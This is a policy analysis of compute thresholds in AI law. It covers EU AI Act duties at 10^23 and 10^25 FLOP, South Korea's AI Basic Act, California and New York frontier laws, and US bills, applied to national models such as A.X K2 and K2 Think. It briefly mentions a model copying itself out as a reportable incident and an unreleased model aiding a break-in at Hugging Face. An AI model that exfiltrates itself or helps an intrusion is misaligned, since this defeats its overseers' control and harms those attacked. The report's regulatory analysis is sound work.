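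A moving threshold would keep a regulator's workload stable and spare most national programs for as long as they trail the leaders. It would also be harder to plan around, since a rival's release could change the cutoff in the middle of a training run. Kumar and Manning suggest limiting this problem by fixing the cutoff for three months at a time. Their larger reservation is that the better choice depends on where the risk comes from. A model's distance from the frontier matters if the model is dangerous mainly because it can do things nobody has had time to prepare for. But if 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, that model is just as dangerous after a hundred others have overtaken it.

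## The EU AI Act: duties at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

The EU's thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP are the lowest in any law now in force, so they affect national programs first. SK Telecom's A.X K2 is a good example because its estimated training compute of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP is well clear of both thresholds, at 16 times the lower one and about a sixth of the upper one. SK Telecom released the model for download under Apache 2.0, a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including for profit.

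### How a Korean company becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act's duties for models fall on providers. A provider can be a company, a public authority or any other body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It can be based anywhere and need not charge for the model. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity.

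According to the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can place a model on the EU market by selling online access, building the model into an app, or uploading it to a public repository that people in the EU can download from. The provider of an uploaded model is its developer, not the site that hosts it. SK Telecom therefore most likely became a provider when it put A.X K2 on Hugging Face, even if it had no European customers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading.

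The words "commercial activity" leave more doubt about universities and nonprofits than about SK Telecom, which sells AI services that a free model helps to advertise. Apertus comes from two public universities and a national research center, and BharatGen is a nonprofit. The Commission hinted at its view when it set the lower threshold. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after deciding that the Act should not cover the smaller models among its examples, which noncommercial groups had trained purely for research. This hint gives Apertus's developers little protection, because their model is well above 10^23 and anyone can build a product on it. BharatGen's Param-1, at 8.7 × 10^22, is above the draft threshold but below the final one.

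Many national models also involve several organizations. When a consortium has a model developed and releases it, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself. The question of who counts as the provider will also arise for the South Korean government's planned frontier program if several companies share the work.

Keeping a model in-house doesn't always avoid the Act. The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, raises the issue because an unreleased OpenAI research model played a large part in a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Aramco's Metabrain, trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, could come under the Act's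 heaviest duties this way, for instance if Aramco used it to screen job applicants in Europe.

### What happens if the developer excludes the EU

A developer can avoid becoming a provider by ruling out distribution and use of its model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover use inside products meant for the EU. Whoever then brings the model into the EU takes on the provider's duties.

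Suppose SK Telecom had excluded the EU, and a German software company built A.X K2 into an assistant for European hospitals anyway. The German company would become the provider of A.X K2 and would have to publish a summary of training text it had never seen. Without the exclusion, SK Telecom would become the provider as soon as the assistant went on sale, even if SK Telecom had handed over the model only in Seoul.

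An open-weight developer that excludes the EU has to give up a standard license such as Apache 2.0, which contains no regional ban. The Commission does not say what makes an exclusion clear enough. A sentence in the license might be sufficient, or the developer might also have to block downloads from European IP addresses. SK Telecom would also lose European users, and the duties it would avoid are fairly light for a model like A.X K2.

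### Above 10^23 FLOP

A.X K2 generates text and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so it meets the Commission's test for a general-purpose AI model. Providers of such models normally have five duties, which the European Commission sets out in its FAQ:

- They keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It covers the model's design, data, training compute and energy use, and the AI Office sees it only on request.
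- They give other companies the information needed to build products on the model, without waiting to be asked.
- They adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect owners' opt-outs.
- They publish a summary of the training content.
- If they are based outside the EU, they appoint a representative there before releasing the model.

An open-source provider below the upper threshold is exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. To qualify, it must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. The license must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider can't make money from access to it. The provider may still sell optional extras. For example, SK Telecom could charge for a hosted version of A.X K2 as long as the free download remained fully usable.

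Assuming it meets these conditions, SK Telecom still has two duties for A.X K2, the copyright policy and the training summary. The policy has to follow EU law even though the company is Korean. The Commission kept these duties for open models because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about its training data.

Below 10^25 FLOP, how much a provider has to do depends more on its model's license than on the model's training compute. Motif 3 took about 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than A.X K2, but its provider has more duties. Its license bars commercial use without permission from Motif Technologies. The Commission says a model doesn't qualify for the open-source exemptions if its license limits it to noncommercial use or requires a separate license for commercial use. Motif Technologies therefore has all five duties if it offers the model in the EU.

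| | Motif 3 | A.X K2 | Hypothetical successor to A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| License | Commercial use needs permission | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for the AI Office and for other companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes, unless the Commission accepts a challenge |

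Providers record training compute in their technical documentation, which the exemption allows open-source providers to omit. The AI Office therefore has no routine way to learn how close an open-source model is to the upper threshold. It can request the figure, but if the provider has no representative in the EU, it may have to pursue the request abroad, for example in Seoul or Abu Dhabi.

The extension to August 2, 2027 for older models covers the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 180B and Falcon-H1. The institute doesn't have to retrain them if that is impossible, or reconstruct lost records of their data if the cost would be disproportionate, but it has to disclose the gaps. All the models from South Korea's contest came out too late to qualify for the extension.

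### Counting toward 10^25

Some of the European Commission's more detailed rules for the cumulative count make a large difference to models near the upper threshold.

A developer may leave out calculations that it repeated only to save memory, as SK Telecom and the UAE's K2 Team both did in training. For EU purposes, A.X K2 therefore counts at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP including post-training, not the 2.2 × 10^24 estimated with the repeated work. K2-V2 drops from about 9.1 × 10^24 to 7.3 × 10^24, comfortably below 10^25. A developer that estimates compute from its hardware will get too high a figure unless it excludes the repeated work from the utilization rate, because chips are also busy during that work.

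The compute used to generate private synthetic text counts toward the total, and SK Telecom hasn't said how much it used for A.X K2. This can't change A.X K2's classification, because SK Telecom would have had to generate about 120 trillion tokens with a model of 35 billion active parameters to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP. Synthetic text could matter for a model much nearer the threshold. If the main run took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, generating 15 trillion tokens with a model of the same 35 billion active parameters would add 1.05 × 10^24 and bring the total just over 10^25.

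That developer might get back under the threshold by publishing the text. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This reason doesn't apply to a company that generated the text itself, so the Commission could object, but the exclusion as written makes no exception for such a company.

The compute a developer must count also depends on how it combines models. If it trains specialist models and then trains a final model to imitate them, it need not count the specialists' training compute, because the Commission excludes the "parent" models in distillation. If it instead merges the specialists' parameters into the final model, it must add their training compute. Motif Technologies and Upstage both used distillation, which gives the lower total.

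The guidelines don't specify whether Solar Open 2's compute total should include the whole earlier training run or only the share belonging to the parameters Upstage copied, but the total is far below the threshold either way.

### K-EXAONE 2.0, K2 Think and the one-third test

LG AI Research enlarged its own earlier model to make K-EXAONE 2.0, while a UAE university and G42 built K2 Think on a model from Alibaba. The Commission treats these cases very differently because only LG was further training its own model.

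When a provider keeps developing its own model, the Commission treats all versions as one model, starting from the first large pre-training run. Even if LG argued that K-EXAONE 2.0 is a new model because it had its own large pre-training run, the compute behind its inherited parameters would still count. The total for K-EXAONE 2.0, including the first model, is therefore an estimated 3.3 to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. LG could reach 10^25 by training it on another 23 to 30 trillion tokens, whether in one release or several.

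Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission defines as using more than a third of the compute used for the original training. Alibaba trained the model behind K2 Think with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is about 1.2 × 10^24. To reach it, the Emirati team would have had to train the model on about 6 trillion tokens, far more than such adaptations normally use. The team is therefore probably not a provider of a general-purpose model, though it may have separate duties for any chatbot or other system it offers in Europe. Alibaba keeps the duties for the underlying model. If the university built a later K2 Think on its own K2-V2, the one-third test would not apply, and the two would count as one model.

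A relative test can produce odd results, as with the Saudi data authority's adapted ALLaM models. The authority's further training used 60 percent as much compute as Meta's original run for the 13-billion-parameter version, and 30 percent as much for the 70-billion-parameter one. If it offered both in the EU, it would be the provider of the smaller model but not the larger one, although it used well over twice as much compute on the larger. The Commission chose a relative test to treat models of all sizes alike, since changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one.

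A modifier that crosses the one-third threshold has lighter duties than the original provider. It only has to document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the data it added.

The test becomes much stricter if the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer modifying a base model the size of K2 Think's would reach that after about 170 billion tokens instead of 6 trillion. A national program that adapts a foreign model is therefore more likely to become a provider if the original developer publishes little about it. Alibaba published enough about K2 Think's base model to make an estimate possible.

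The rules also seem to leave a gap just below the upper threshold. If a developer trains another company's 8 × 10^24 FLOP model with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP more, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original. Under the ordinary tests, the modifier is not a provider and the original company's model is below the threshold, so nobody would have systemic-risk duties for the result. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still hold the modifier responsible. The gap exists for any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a range that may include Mistral Large 3.

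### A successor at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Now suppose SK Telecom plans a successor to A.X K2 with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, and intends to release it worldwide under the same license. Training would take:

6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

SK Telecom would have to make this estimate before the main run began. Once it knew that the model would pass 10^25 FLOP, it would have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the expected compute to two significant figures and the method used to estimate it. If it had estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it would have to keep checking its compute use throughout training and any further development of the model.

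An early estimate can easily be wrong. A.X K1 seems to have taken about 30 percent less compute than SK Telecom planned. With the same shortfall, the successor would finish at 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and SK Telecom would have notified the Commission about a model that never crossed the 10^25 threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's research center, proposes notification when a developer commits its resources to the run. It also calls for more clarity about how certain the developer has to be that the model will cross the threshold.

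The Apache license would no longer exempt SK Telecom from anything. The company would owe both kinds of documentation and need an EU representative. It would also take on the duties for systemic-risk models:

- It would evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful.
- It would assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole throughout the model's life.
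- It would record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The office includes serious security breaches among these, such as the theft of parameters or a model copying itself out.
- It would protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

Some of these duties fit an open-weight model poorly. SK Telecom could protect the parameters from theft during training, but anyone could download them after publication. It could then correct a fault in its own copy but not in those already downloaded, so it would have to do most of its risk reduction before release. One way to do this is outside testing, which Large 4 underwent for three weeks before Mistral published its parameters.

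### Contesting the classification

SK Telecom could avoid most of this by arguing, in the same notification, that its model is not among the most advanced. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it is. The European Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level and expects the standard to rise as models improve.

A national program would have a good argument against the presumption. The successor would exceed the threshold by only 20 percent, while the leading models use roughly 80 times as much compute. The Commission considers both the size of the excess and actual or forecast benchmark results. SK Telecom would do best to add details of the model's design, data and training methods, because the provider bears the burden of proof and its evidence has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

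Safeguards are not a valid argument against the classification. If SK Telecom said that its model was powerful but trained to refuse dangerous requests, the Commission would count the refusals as part of the required risk reduction and keep the classification.

The duties also continue while the Commission decides. A company that expects to win still has to prepare evaluations and security measures, or risk being in breach if it loses. If it wins, the systemic-risk duties end when it learns of the decision, and the open-source exemptions should become available again. It has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much stronger than forecast.

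The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can request a reassessment after at least six months, but must give new reasons. A.X K2 looks unlikely to be designated for now, but a much more efficient successor could be, even below the threshold.

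### Enforcement since August 2, 2026

During the duties' first year, the Commission could not punish providers for ignoring them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information and evaluate models. It can do so even before a model is released (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

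The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, because 3 percent of its turnover would be less than that. For a start-up like Upstage, a fine near the maximum would be a far larger share of revenue than any fine could be for SK Telecom. The Commission can set a lower amount and may consider whether a provider has followed the code of practice.

A provider that doesn't sign the code has to show how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information and access. Most leading Western developers have signed, with Meta the notable exception (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). As part of its transitional arrangements, the European Commission promised to give particular consideration to companies releasing their first systemic-risk model after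 August 2025. Because those arrangements are transitional, a Korean company releasing its first such model in 2027 may not benefit much.

The AI Office will usually talk to providers before penalizing them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions as the office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. The office is also short of staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36 people. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 40 new models worldwide will pass 10^25 FLOP in 2027, more than one for each member of the unit, though developers won't offer all of them in Europe.

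Outside help makes up for some of this. The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and it has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that want to report the provider of a model they build on, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office may well first hear of a problem with a Korean or Emirati model through a complaint from a European customer.

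The AI Office's first known enforcement test involves much larger developers. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) links it to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, and Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission's two notices about its new powers name no developer from the six countries and no designated model. With so few staff, the AI Office is unlikely to prioritize a national model just above 10^25 FLOP unless someone complains or an incident occurs.

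The Commission would struggle to force a foreign open-weight developer to comply. It could order SK Telecom to stop offering a model in the EU, and Hugging Face could take down the model's page, but a recall would not erase the copies already on European computers. A fine is easier to collect from a company with European sales or property. Developers that want to sell services in Europe have much more to lose than those that only publish model files.

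The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its best-known changes concern AI systems, the products built on models. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. Enforcement of the duties for models began in August 2026 as planned. The amendments also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, as the guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. The office now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so if SK Telecom offered a chatbot based on A.X K2 in Europe, it would usually deal with the AI Office about both the chatbot and the model.

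### The dispute over raising 10^25

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies. For France, these clearly include Mistral. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt Mistral Large 4 and the hypothetical A.X K2 successor from the heavier duties without their developers having to contest those duties, and would still cover models like the current leaders.

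Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped draft the code of practice, also supported revising the threshold, along with giving developers a way to rebut the classification. Erben and colleagues, including Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2024 defense of compute thresholds, recommend regular reviews by regulators and expert groups so that the threshold can keep changing. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* suggests a measure that doesn't depend on compute. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a few numbers that summarize a model's general ability. Officials could then compare these numbers with those of the most advanced models.

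Whether the threshold should go up depends on its purpose. Under the Act, the Commission must take better algorithms and more efficient hardware into account when it adjusts the figure. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold over time if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, but if the aim is to identify the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with them. The Act's definition of systemic risk favors identifying the most advanced models, which strengthens the French and German case, at least as a reading of the law.

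The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole AI Act. It was due to brief national governments on its plans in September 2025. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the same note gave low priority to new criteria for designating systemic-risk models. Those criteria would help officials deal with very capable models below the threshold, so delaying them makes the Act depend more on the threshold.

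By April the Commission still had not committed to a new threshold, according to Bertuzzi, and no later change is known. Any change would make planning harder for developers of long training runs, who need to know before a run starts which duties will apply when it ends. Until the Commission acts, the right to contest is the closest thing national programs have to a moving threshold. It can exempt a model far behind the leaders, but the developer has to argue the case for each model and comply while waiting for a decision.

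## South Korean and American laws that begin at 10^26 FLOP

The South Korean and American thresholds are ten times as high as the EU's upper one, and no known model from the six countries reaches them. Mistral and the frontier program planned by South Korea seem the most likely to do so. The laws all use the 10^26 figure but attach different conditions to it, so a developer can have heavy duties for a model in one place and almost none for the same model in another.

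### What South Korea requires besides 10^26 FLOP

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, which sets the details, took effect on January 22, 2026. Most of the Act applies regardless of training compute. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users so in advance and label its output. The Act also sets duties for "high-impact" AI, used in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Parts of the Act therefore already apply to a chatbot that SK Telecom builds on A.X K2, although the model was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

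Article 32 contains the duties for very large models. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's summary of the final rules, a model has to meet three conditions before Article 32 applies:

- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It uses cutting-edge AI technology.
- It is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

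The second and third conditions give the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, a lot of discretion. The ministry's guidelines may narrow that discretion, but Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes them as interpretive and likely to change.

The second condition could act as a threshold that rises as leading models use more compute. Those models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, so a developer with a model at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could argue that its technology is no longer cutting-edge. That argument would be awkward for a developer in the planned frontier program, which is meant to build a cutting-edge model with public money.

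A company whose model meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life cycle. It must also set up a risk management system and submit the results to the science minister. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that adds reporting deadlines and rules for handling incidents. The model can also count as high-impact AI, for example if a bank uses it to screen loans. Its provider would then have two sets of duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

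### Foreign companies, fines and the grace period

The Act also applies to AI systems outside South Korea if they affect users or markets in the country, according to the law firm Cooley. A Gulf developer with Korean customers would have the same duties under Article 32 as SK Telecom. If it has no office in South Korea, it must also name a domestic representative when it meets any of these tests:

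- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million).
- Its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million).
- It averaged more than a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

Shin & Kim add a fourth trigger for having to appoint a representative, a past fine for violating a corrective order. The representative, which can be a law firm, submits the Article 32 results and deals with the ministry.

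The test for AI revenue is the easiest to meet. A developer with $400 million in revenue fails the first test but passes the second if as little as 2 percent of that revenue comes from AI services, assuming the ministry counts worldwide sales. A developer that only publishes free model files might meet none of the tests, because it has no AI revenue and can't count the people who run their own copies. It could still have duties under Article 32, but the ministry would have nobody in South Korea to contact.

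Fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a foreign company that fails to name a representative. If a company neglects its safety duties, the ministry would first issue a corrective order, and would fine the company only if it ignored the order. Training on 10,000 B200s costs about $36,800 an hour at April 2026 rental prices, so the largest fine equals roughly half an hour of training. A developer would worry much more about the ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety.

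For now the ministry is barely enforcing the Act. It promised a grace period of at least one year, ending no earlier than January 22, 2027. The September 2025 plan would have suspended only fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The final version also suspends investigations, except in very serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions.

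### Whether any model meets the Korean threshold

The ministry based the figure of 10^26 FLOP on an American national security memorandum, according to The Asia Business Daily. In September 2025, the ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad met the standard, though it expected some would soon. Officials repeated this in January 2026, two days before the law took effect.

The first statement was probably already wrong if it referred to compute alone. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with well over 10^26 FLOP. Officials may have relied only on figures that developers had confirmed, or decided that no model met all three conditions. The second explanation is hard to believe, because the most advanced models surely use cutting-edge technology.

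The training compute of the leading models has since grown well past the threshold. No model known to exceed it is Korean, so in practice Article 32 now concerns mainly American developers with Korean users. The ministry is not known to have made any later statement.

Jie also reported that officials described the safety duties as a world first. That claim is doubtful because the EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP already applied by then, and California's law had taken effect three weeks earlier.

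### A ministry that funds the models it regulates

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs the national model contest and enforces the AI Basic Act. If a team in the contest trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, the ministry would judge whether the model met the other two conditions, review the company's safety results and decide whether to order changes. The ministry could also order the suspension of a project that it had presented as a national success.

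There is no sign that the ministry chose 10^26 to protect these teams. A threshold of 10^25 would also have exempted every model in the contest so far. The conflict of interest will matter more for the frontier program, whose first model could easily exceed 10^25 FLOP while staying below 10^26. The Act gives a legal basis to an AI Safety Institute that oversees safety assessments, and the institute's findings could make it harder for the ministry to overlook a problem.

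The ministry's double role also gives it a stronger means of enforcement than the fine, because it could make safety testing a condition of receiving public chips. This would work at any amount of training compute, but only for companies that want the government's support.

Critics of the Act disagree about whether it requires too much or too little. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the compute threshold a blunt obligation and says regulators should assess how systems perform instead of how well companies document their processes. *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025), from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that Korean civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while people in industry warned that it would make Korean AI less competitive. The title of Min's *South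 Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* suggests that it also finds the law too weak.

On Article 32, the civil society groups have the better case. The threshold currently places no burden on Korean developers because none of their models is near it, so worries about competitiveness make more sense for the labeling and high-impact rules. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, defended the law as a basic foundation that the government can build on, and told reporters that perfection was not the reason it passed. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the ministry kept its draft decree largely unchanged after the public consultation.

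### California and New York

Under California's Senate Bill 53, anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". The count includes both integer and floating-point operations, and it covers later training as well as the original run. The definition has no equivalent of South Korea's second and third conditions.

A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same compute figure and the same two tiers. In both states the revenue condition applies only to the upper tier (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), so a small company can be a frontier developer.

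All frontier developers in California must publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions when they release it. They must not make false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also must not punish employees who report serious dangers.

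Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Their release reports must summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks and whether outsiders took part in the assessments. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

California's Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that skips its release report breaks the law but can't be fined under it, although its employees can still sue over retaliation.

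New York's law imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and also appear to apply only to large frontier developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after California's.

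Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes both laws as transparency and incident-reporting rules. California may go further, since it has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### When a foreign developer would fall under the state laws

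Both New York's and California's laws can cover a foreign frontier developer with no local office. New York's law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. California's has no such clause, but the US Constitution allows a state to regulate a company only if the company has some connection with the state. Selling access to Californians would almost certainly be enough. Uploading model files that Californians can download for free is a weaker connection, though both states count it as deployment.

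A developer's staff can also connect it to a jurisdiction. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models has staff in Silicon Valley. If they helped train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, California would have a good case that its law applied even before the university released the model.

California is more lenient than the EU toward developers who adapt someone else's large model. A company or team counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations. The K2 Think team would not become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning an American open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. For an enlarged model like K-EXAONE 2.0, LG AI Research would have to add both rounds of training together because it did both itself.

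Ownership can move a national developer into the upper tier, because California treats companies under common control as affiliates and counts their revenue together. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund controls HUMAIN, so the fund's revenue, which is far above $500 million, would probably count toward HUMAIN's. The South Korean government supplies chips to Upstage but doesn't control it, so only the revenue of Upstage's own group would count. SK Telecom earns billions of dollars a year from its phone business and would be a large frontier developer from the start. It is less clear how to classify a government research center such as the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, since a state budget isn't ordinary revenue.

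State-owned companies might claim immunity from American courts. Federal law makes an exception for commercial activity, which should cover paid access to a model but fits a free download less well. The Attorney General would still have to collect any fine from a company whose property may be mostly abroad.

### Three proposals in Congress

No US federal law bases duties on training compute, but Congress had three serious proposals before it in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

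The FRONTIER Act is the furthest developed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it, as California does.

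The text would apply to foreign developers that do business with the United States. It covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. A Korean company that sold access to American customers would be covered, but one that served only South Korea and the Gulf would not.

The bill divides developers into three tiers based on the revenue and AI spending of each developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

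| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

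A national program could reach the large tier through spending rather than sales. South Korea's frontier program has a budget of just over $3 billion, so a company that spent a third of that on AI development would meet the spending test. The revenue threshold of $50 million over three years is low.

The proposed fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, are much higher than those in the states. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and fine violators of the order up to $10 million a day. Such an order could stop a Korean company from offering its model to Americans, but it would be much harder to enforce against training in Seoul.

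Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. They would have to review it at least every two years and take better algorithms into account. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower a threshold, so officials might see a need to lower it but have no power to do so. Because the threshold could only go up, it might rise further above the compute that national programs use as the frontier advances.

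Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte as a sponsor. It adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself and drops the July bill's ban on new state rules for frontier models. Bullock had objected to a similar ban in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which he otherwise considered the best federal framework yet proposed. David Sacks criticized a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, but it isn't clear which proposal contained it, so the compute threshold may have changed too. A cutoff that low would probably cover Mistral Large 4.

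Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as writing the Trump administration's current practice into law. Their comparison gives no compute threshold for the bill and does not settle how it would treat foreign developers. A pre-release approval rule would be easy to apply to foreign companies selling in the United States, and American developers would probably object to a licensing system that exempted their foreign competitors.

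The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but their comparison also omits its compute threshold and whether it would apply to foreign developers. An American agency couldn't place its staff in a laboratory in Seoul or Riyadh without permission, but it could make that permission a condition of access to the American market. Most of the measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028, around the earliest time that South Korea's frontier program could have a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

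### One model under each law

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, has $400 million in yearly revenue, mostly from AI services, and has spent $700 million on AI over three years. It sells access to the model in South Korea, California and New York. The table covers two possible owners: a Korean start-up that receives public chips but is privately controlled, and a company controlled by a Gulf sovereign wealth fund with billions of dollars in revenue. The Gulf company would also need American licenses for its chips, regardless of what it trained on them.

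The model is 20 percent above the threshold, so how each law counts compute could determine whether the model crosses it. If 3 × 10^25 FLOP went into reinforcement learning, the main run alone would be below 10^26. California's law counts both the main run and reinforcement learning, and South Korea's cumulative standard probably does too.

| Law or proposal | Korean start-up | Company controlled by a Gulf fund | Largest fine |
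|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Article 32 duties if the model also meets the other two conditions | Same duties; must name a representative if it has no Korean office | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| California, SB 53 | Basic duties of a frontier developer | Duties of a large frontier developer, because the fund's revenue probably counts | Start-up: none; Gulf company: $1 million per violation |
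| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Basic duties of a frontier developer | Probably the duties of a large frontier developer | Start-up: probably none; Gulf company: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
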